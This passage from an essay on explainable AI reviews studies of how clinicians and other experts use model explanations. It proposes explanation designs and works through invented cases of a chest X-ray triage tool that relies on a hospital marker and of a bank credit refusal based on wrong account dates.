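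The AI raised the participants' accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, but the AI alone was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%. They could have done about as well by accepting every suggestion without reading anything. The hope is that explanations will help a person and a model do better together than either would alone, but that did not happen in this experiment.

Experts, like lay people, use shortcuts, and the explanation they like best may not be the one that reveals errors. Radiologists interviewed for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, most trusted explanations that followed clinical reasoning, but a different type let them verify individual lesions and catch local errors. Kraft and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface forced them to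 stop and think. Spillner and colleagues note that participants liked those interfaces less.

The evidence on experts is limited. Kraft and colleagues cite estimates that only about 20% of XAI evaluations involve users, and about 5% involve real users doing their real work. The systematic review of medical imaging rated eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. The one it considered most rigorous had 118 participants, none of them experts. Another of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated saliency maps highly for trust and understandability, but it didn't test how they would use the maps.

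Experiments also rarely vary the faithfulness of an explanation while keeping the advice the same, although this would show most directly whether faithfulness matters to the person using it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one attempt, in which researchers shuffled the reasons for an AI's insulin doses and showed them to clinicians without saying they were false. The test used only ten cases, and experts checked that none of the shuffled reasons was medically plausible, so clinicians could have rejected them on medical grounds alone. Medical knowledge would not have helped them in the same way if an explanation was medically sensible but false about the model, like the lung map for the model that relies on the marker.

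## Choosing an explanation design

The people who design explanations have to guard against this, because readers often can't. An explanation design, or design pattern, is a reusable way of choosing, wording and presenting explanations for a certain kind of user and decision. Five designs cover most of the readers discussed so far:

- faithful content in experts' concepts
- two separately labelled explanations, one of the model and one of the case
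- pointers to evidence that the expert can check directly
- a warning when the model's reasons depart from the expected ones
- an explanation of the subject that makes no claim about the model

Researchers have watched clinicians in Norway use pointers to evidence. Support for the other four designs comes from related work rather than from a trial or documented deployment of the whole design, although such trials may exist.

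### Faithful content in experts' concepts

"Fluid around the lung" tells a radiologist much more than a list of influential pixels. To find out whether a pneumonia model responds to this fluid, developers can collect X-rays with and without it and record the network's internal activity for each image. They then look for a direction in that activity that separates the two groups, shift the activity along it, and measure how much the pneumonia score changes. If the score changes a lot, the explanation can name the fluid.

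The explanation should also report what the developers couldn't translate into named concepts. Suppose a patient's score is 0.60 above the average, and the named concepts account for 0.25 of that. The explanation should list the other 0.35 as "unexplained", because it could come from the marker in the corner.

This design suits auditors, and developers who work with clinicians. It also suits refused applicants if it uses everyday words instead of clinical ones. A tester can check an explanation by editing the fluid out of the image and seeing whether the score falls as the explanation implies. The design fails when the examples of a concept also share something else. If most of the X-rays with fluid came from the hospital that prints the marker, the direction that separates X-rays with fluid from those without will partly reflect the marker, and the explanation will attribute the marker's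 effect to the fluid.

### Two labelled explanations

A radiologist's screen could have one panel headed "What affected the model's score", which lists the marker, and another headed "Findings on this X-ray", which describes the opacity in the lung. The findings have to come from a person or from a separate system that doesn't try to justify the first model's output. Using two panels suits a clinician who both examines the evidence and decides how far to rely on the model, or a loan officer who reviews a score before making her own decision.

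The model panel needs a faithfulness test, and an expert needs to review the findings. The labels need testing too, for example by asking readers which panel would change if the hospital replaced the model. Participants in Naveed and colleagues' study tended to treat the two questions as one, and a reader who does that may trust a bad model because the findings shown beside its panel are sound. When the panels conflict, readers should see a notice at the top.

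### Pointers to evidence: predicting cerebral palsy

For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues followed a Norwegian development team for 18 months. The team had a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Other researchers had trained it on 557 videos that a hospital and a university had gathered over 17 years. Specially trained clinicians usually can't diagnose the condition with confidence until a child is between one and two, but treatment works better if it starts before six months. The clinicians also rely heavily on what one of them called a "gut feeling".

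The team first tried standard explanation methods, but couldn't produce anything that satisfied clinicians. It then asked the clinicians what they wanted, but they couldn't say, even when shown mock-ups. So the team showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. For the first infant, the model gave a risk of 1%, the clinicians agreed, and nobody asked anything. For the second, it again gave 1%, but a clinician named Hanne was slightly worried about the child and asked, "Is it possible for me to see what the model has seen?"

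The developers spent three days watching how the clinicians made decisions. In one case, a clinician saw signs of cerebral palsy in a video and her two colleagues didn't. She played a ten-second stretch three times, pointing and making doubtful noises, until they saw it too. She said little about her reasons. The developers guessed that clinicians might be willing to treat the model like a colleague who points at the screen, so they graphed the model's risk estimate for every five seconds of video.

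The clinicians were confident that the third infant was healthy, and the model gave a risk of 8%. The graph rose only at the end, so they replayed the last 30 seconds and found a clenched fist, which can be a sign of the condition but is usually a coincidence if nothing else is wrong. Hanne said she could now compare her own observations with the model's.

The eighth infant was the hardest test of the graph. The clinicians thought the risk was low, but the model put it at 76%. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She rewatched the video and did a structured assessment of the child's movements, on which the child did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

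Sporsem and colleagues conclude that the clinicians wanted material to compare with their own judgement, not an explanation of how the model works. They propose "evaluative requirements", which specify the evidence a system must show so that users can test their own hypotheses. The idea comes from Tim Miller, a researcher who wants AI to stop recommending one answer and defending it. In his example, a skin cancer tool offers several plausible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, and the doctor chooses. The cerebral palsy tool only partly follows this approach, because it still gives a single overall risk.

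The conclusion fits what the clinicians did, but Hanne's question can also be read differently. She asked what the model had seen, and the graph showed when the risk was high but not which movement had raised it. She noticed the clenched fist herself, and the model could have been responding to something else in those 30 seconds. Sporsem and colleagues themselves warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians assume that the system reasons as they do and then check it less carefully.

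The study also gives little evidence on whether the tool improves care. It covered nine infants and three clinicians, who saw each prediction only after they had decided on treatment. About nine in ten infants in such screening programmes don't have cerebral palsy, so the tool and the clinicians could be expected to agree often on low risk. Two of the paper's authors were also informants in the study, and one of them may profit from the tool. The study does document the search for a design well. The researchers found one by watching clinicians disagree over a video, after asking them had failed.

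Pointers suit experts who have the evidence and time to examine it, but not a refused applicant or anyone whose decision depends on the model's reasons. A team can check the pointers by cutting the high-risk stretches from a video and seeing whether the model's overall risk estimate falls. It can also show clinicians high-risk and ordinary stretches, unlabeled, and ask where they see more signs. The design fails if it leads people to neglect the rest of the video, so someone still has to watch all of it.

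### Warnings about unexpected reasons

If an explanation is meant to trigger a warning, experts decide in advance which reasons would be acceptable. For a chest X-ray, the system might warn somebody unless most of the credit in a saliency map falls inside the chest. This works only if the map is faithful, meaning that it shows which parts of the image the model actually relied on.

Warnings are most useful to auditors and to staff who monitor a model across many cases, but they can quickly become a nuisance to a clinician. In an invented example, a hospital takes 5,000 X-rays a month, and the model relies on the marker in 100 of them. The warning catches 90% of these and goes off by mistake for 5% of the rest. The hospital gets 90 true warnings and 245 false ones, so nearly three in four are false. A radiologist would soon stop reading them, but a monitoring team that saw all 335 together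 would notice how many concerned the same corner.

The hospital can check a warning by adding a marker to X-rays that had none, confirming that the score changes, and counting how often the warning appears. A missed warning is a more serious failure. Chest drains have misled models looking for a collapsed lung, but they lie inside the chest, so the rule wouldn't flag them, and readers may take the absence of a warning as approval. A warning also doesn't show whether the model's reason is bad or just new.

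### Explanations that make no claim about the model

A trainee who wants to know how pneumonia shows up on an X-ray needs a good textbook page. Experts should check the page against current knowledge, and the team should ask readers what they learned about the model from it, to which the correct answer is "nothing". Readers are more likely to answer correctly if the page is separate from any prediction, has a heading such as "About pneumonia", and doesn't mention the patient. The page fails when it appears under a prediction, as the pharmacology did under the nurse's dosing recommendation.

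### Patterns from paediatricians

These designs don't specify which facts to show on the screen. Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, worked this out for a system to help paediatricians with diagnosis. They first collected 20 kinds of information from the medical literature, such as evidence against a diagnosis or a comparison with similar patients. They then gave six experienced Dutch paediatricians the file of an invented seven-year-old whose behaviour suggested ADHD. The paediatricians rated how important each kind of information would be when they explained the diagnosis to a colleague or a parent, and when a computer explained its diagnosis to them.

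Seven kinds got the top rating from most of the six and the next highest from the others, whether or not the computer agreed with them:

- the information the system had used
- the evidence for the diagnosis
- the evidence against it
- other possible diagnoses
- how certain the system was
- what further information would make it more certain
- how well it had done on similar patients

Schoonderwoerd and colleagues turned all 20 kinds into 12 patterns. Each pattern has a problem in the form "the user needs to know X", an example screen, and a rationale where the design choice wasn't obvious. The table sorts the patterns by what they mainly describe, which also helps determine which check each one needs.

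| Mainly about | Patterns | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output and reasons | Certainty; evidence for and against; alternative diagnoses; why this diagnosis and not another; what a different value would change; what would raise certainty | Faithfulness tests |
| The model's record | Performance on similar cases | Results on new patients |
| The patient's file and past cases | Information available and relevant; where a value came from; similar cases; typical cases | Accuracy of the records |
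| The condition | Description and prevalence | Expert review |

The researchers revised some design choices several times. For example, they first expressed certainty as a probability, but found that people could mistake 50% for a random guess, even when no other diagnosis was more likely. They replaced the probability with five levels of certainty in ordinary language.

The same six paediatricians then rated mock-ups of all twelve patterns. They found most of them clear, although one doctor didn't understand the screen for trying out different values and another didn't understand the table of past performance. They considered the description of the condition least helpful for judging when to trust the system. This is reassuring, because it suggests doctors don't automatically take a textbook passage as evidence about a model.

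However, these ratings record only the preferences of six paediatricians considering one fictional child. The system didn't exist, so nobody could test whether its explanations were faithful or whether they would have improved the paediatricians' decisions. The ratings are still evidence against showing evidence only when the doctor and the system disagree, because the paediatricians also wanted it when they agreed with the system.

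Users may not want the whole explanation at once. Maathuis, Kolkman and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing explanation design through interaction patterns in human-AI decision support*, used a study with experts from several fields to develop explanation stream patterns, which set the order in which a user receives explanations. A stream might reveal detail step by step (progressive disclosure). It might also include a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes the user think before going on, such as having a doctor enter a diagnosis before seeing the model's.

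*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports an experiment on progressive disclosure. Participants read about the data behind a property recommendation tool, either in summary or in detail, and either all at once or in steps, then wrote a critique. Those who got the detail in steps wrote the best critiques, and they found the task about as demanding as did those who read only a summary. This supports giving detail in steps to someone assessing a system. But a doctor with four minutes per patient may never open the second step, so anything that could change her decision belongs in the first.

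### Matching the design to the reader

The table starts from the reader's decision and whether it depends on the model, as worked out earlier for deployments in general.

| Reader | Decision | Design | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to fix | Faithful content in experts' concepts | Report the unexplained part |
| Auditor | Whether to approve the model | The same, with warnings collected over many cases | Test on models with known shortcuts |
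| Clinician who can see the evidence | What is wrong with this patient | Pointers to evidence | Let her form her own view first |
| Clinician who can't check a forecast | How far to rely on it | Two labelled explanations | Show the model's past accuracy |
| Loan officer reviewing a score | Whether to overrule it | Two labelled explanations | Record which reasons decided the case |
| Refused applicant | What to contest or change | Faithful content in everyday words | Show the data behind each reason |
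| Scientist | What to test next | Pointers to patterns in the data | Don't present them as causes |
| Student | What to learn | Explanation of the subject only | Keep it away from predictions |

The choice also depends on how much access the organisation has to the model, which is one of the criteria Dhar and colleagues use to sort explanation methods. Methods that trace a network's internal workings need full access and mainly serve developers. Counterfactual explanations need only the ability to run the model, and Dhar and colleagues recommend them for operators, validators and the people a decision affects. A bank that has bought its model can therefore produce and test counterfactuals without the supplier's help, but it can't easily translate the model's internal activity into concepts.

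### An X-ray triage tool, from start to finish

The following deployment and its figures are invented. A hospital uses a model to reorder the list of X-rays waiting for a radiologist. She will read every image in the end, so the main harm from a bad ranking is delay. She can see the evidence for herself, so the hospital chooses pointers, and sends warnings to a monitoring team. The radiologist records her own impression before the outline appears. A typical explanation is:

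> This case moved from 31st to 3rd for possible pneumonia. Of the areas tested, the outlined part of the right lung affected the score most. Replacing it with normal lung lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.31. The outline does not show what the model detected there. Other areas may also be abnormal.

To check faithfulness, the team takes 400 X-rays that the model has moved up. In each, it replaces the outlined area with the same area from a healthy patient's X-ray, then separately does the same with a random area of equal size. The team decided beforehand that the method passes if the outlined area matters more than the random one in at least 95% of the X-rays. It matters more in 372 of them (93%), so the method fails. In 19 of the 28 failures, the patient has pneumonia in both lungs, and the model still responds to one lung when the team replaces the other. Outlining both areas fixes those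 cases. The team then repeats the test on a fresh set of X-rays, because it has adjusted the method to fit the first set.

For the agreement check, three radiologists outline the areas they would cite on 150 X-rays without seeing the model's outlines. The team then looks for X-rays where the model's outline touches none of the radiologists' outlines, rather than trying to raise the overlap. It finds 12, and in nine of them the model's outline is around the marker in the corner.

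The radiologists reject the marker as a reason, but the team still has to establish that the model uses it. It paints over the marker with ordinary background, and the scores fall. It adds the marker to X-rays of healthy patients, and the scores rise. The explanation for these patients must then report the marker:

> Moved from 31st to 3rd, mainly because of an area outside the lungs. Do not rely on this position.

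The hospital returns the list to its old order and has the model retrained on images without the corners before testing it again. It also has to find the patients whose X-rays the tool never explained. If the model relies on the marker, people with pneumonia at the hospital that prints no marker will have received low scores and waited longer. Nobody would have seen an odd outline on their X-rays, because the tool explained only the images it moved up the list.

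### A credit refusal, from start to finish

In a second invented case, a US bank's model gives an applicant a score of 560, and she needs 600. The bank gives her the model's actual reasons in everyday words, as the law requires, and adds the data behind them:

> We refused your application because of your credit score. The main reasons were how long your account has been open (4 months) and missed payments in the past year (2). Please tell us if either of these figures from our records is wrong.

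The last sentence follows the advice in Microsoft's *Pattern 15A* to encourage users to give feedback on individual outputs. The same library has a pattern for "What if?" explanations, which let people try different values and see whether the decision would change. The bank could offer one on its website, provided it runs on the model that refused the applicant. She would see that having a three-year-old account would have raised her score to 615, and that a clean payment record alone would have raised it only to 585.

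To check faithfulness, the bank takes 500 recent refusals and replaces the value of each factor, one at a time, with that of an applicant who narrowly passed. In 470 cases, replacing the factors cited in the notice raises the score more than replacing any other factor. In the other 30, two factors matter only in combination, so the bank changes its procedure to disclose both. It also asks a few applicants to read a notice and say what they would do next.

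For the agreement check, three loan officers read 100 refused applications without seeing the model's reasons and write down their own. Most of their lists are similar to the model's. But in 14 cases the model's main reason is the age of the account, and the officers reject it because these people have been customers for years. The bank finds that all 14 customers came from a smaller bank it took over, and the transfer had reset their accounts' opening dates. The refused applicant's account is nine years old, and with the right date her score is 620 and she gets the loan.

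The model's rule was reasonable, but its data was wrong. The bank corrects the dates and rescores everyone it refused after the takeover. If the bank had replaced the strange reason with one that loan officers found sensible, such as the missed payments, the applicant would have had no cause to question the account's age, and the bank might not have found the error.

A reason for refusal can be bad even when the data behind it is correct. Suppose the model had lowered the applicant's score because she applied on a Sunday. If that were a principal reason for the refusal, the bank would have to state it in the notice. The bank should also stop using the factor and review the refusals that depended on it.

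### When the model has found something new

Experts can also reject a reason because they haven't learned it yet. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't have. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished its chosen lines of play from worse ones. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that human games didn't account for. Then they picked positions to illustrate each concept.

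Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve chess positions based on AlphaZero's concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better after studying these examples. If the researchers had kept only the ideas that matched grandmasters' expectations, they would have thrown out the ones most worth teaching. Translating the ideas into familiar chess terms might also have failed, because a new idea may have no familiar term.

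The evidence is promising but thin. In the journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study preliminary and acknowledge that it was small, with only four players. All four got the lesson, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier positions in the second round. Solving chosen positions as AlphaZero would also doesn't show that the players would win more games.

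AlphaZero had beaten the strongest chess programs, so there was good reason to think its odd moves were sound. Hospitals and banks lack comparable evidence about their models. For example, a pneumonia model's accuracy at the hospitals whose data trained it doesn't show whether an unexpected reason for a prediction is a discovery or a shortcut.

Suppose the triage model now outlines a faint shadow beside the spine that radiologists don't regard as a sign of pneumonia. The team first edits the image to confirm that the shadow affects the score, then tests the model on X-rays from a third hospital with different equipment. A real sign of pneumonia should still work there, while a shortcut that depends on one hospital's habits will probably fail, as the marker would.

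The team also needs a way to diagnose pneumonia that doesn't rely on radiologists reading the same images. If the radiologists' opinions define who has pneumonia, the model will be marked wrong whenever it detects a case they missed. So the team follows 200 patients who have the shadow but no accepted sign, and 200 similar patients who have neither. Laboratory tests and later scans confirm pneumonia in 30 of the first group (15%) and 8 of the second (4%). This difference would strongly suggest that the shadow is part of the disease, but it wouldn't prove it, since the shadow could come from another condition that makes pneumonia more likely.

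The hospital could then use example X-rays to teach half its radiologists to look for the shadow, and see whether they diagnose new patients better than the other half. Until the hospital has the results, the explanation should say that the model uses the shadow but radiologists don't yet accept it as a sign. The model can keep using it to order the list, where a mistake makes some patients wait longer, but a doctor shouldn't prescribe antibiotics because of it.

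A bank also has to consider whether an unfamiliar factor predicts defaults because it stands in for an applicant's race. Loan officers may be right to object to such a factor even if it predicts defaults accurately in every region and every year, so new data on defaults can't show that they are wrong.
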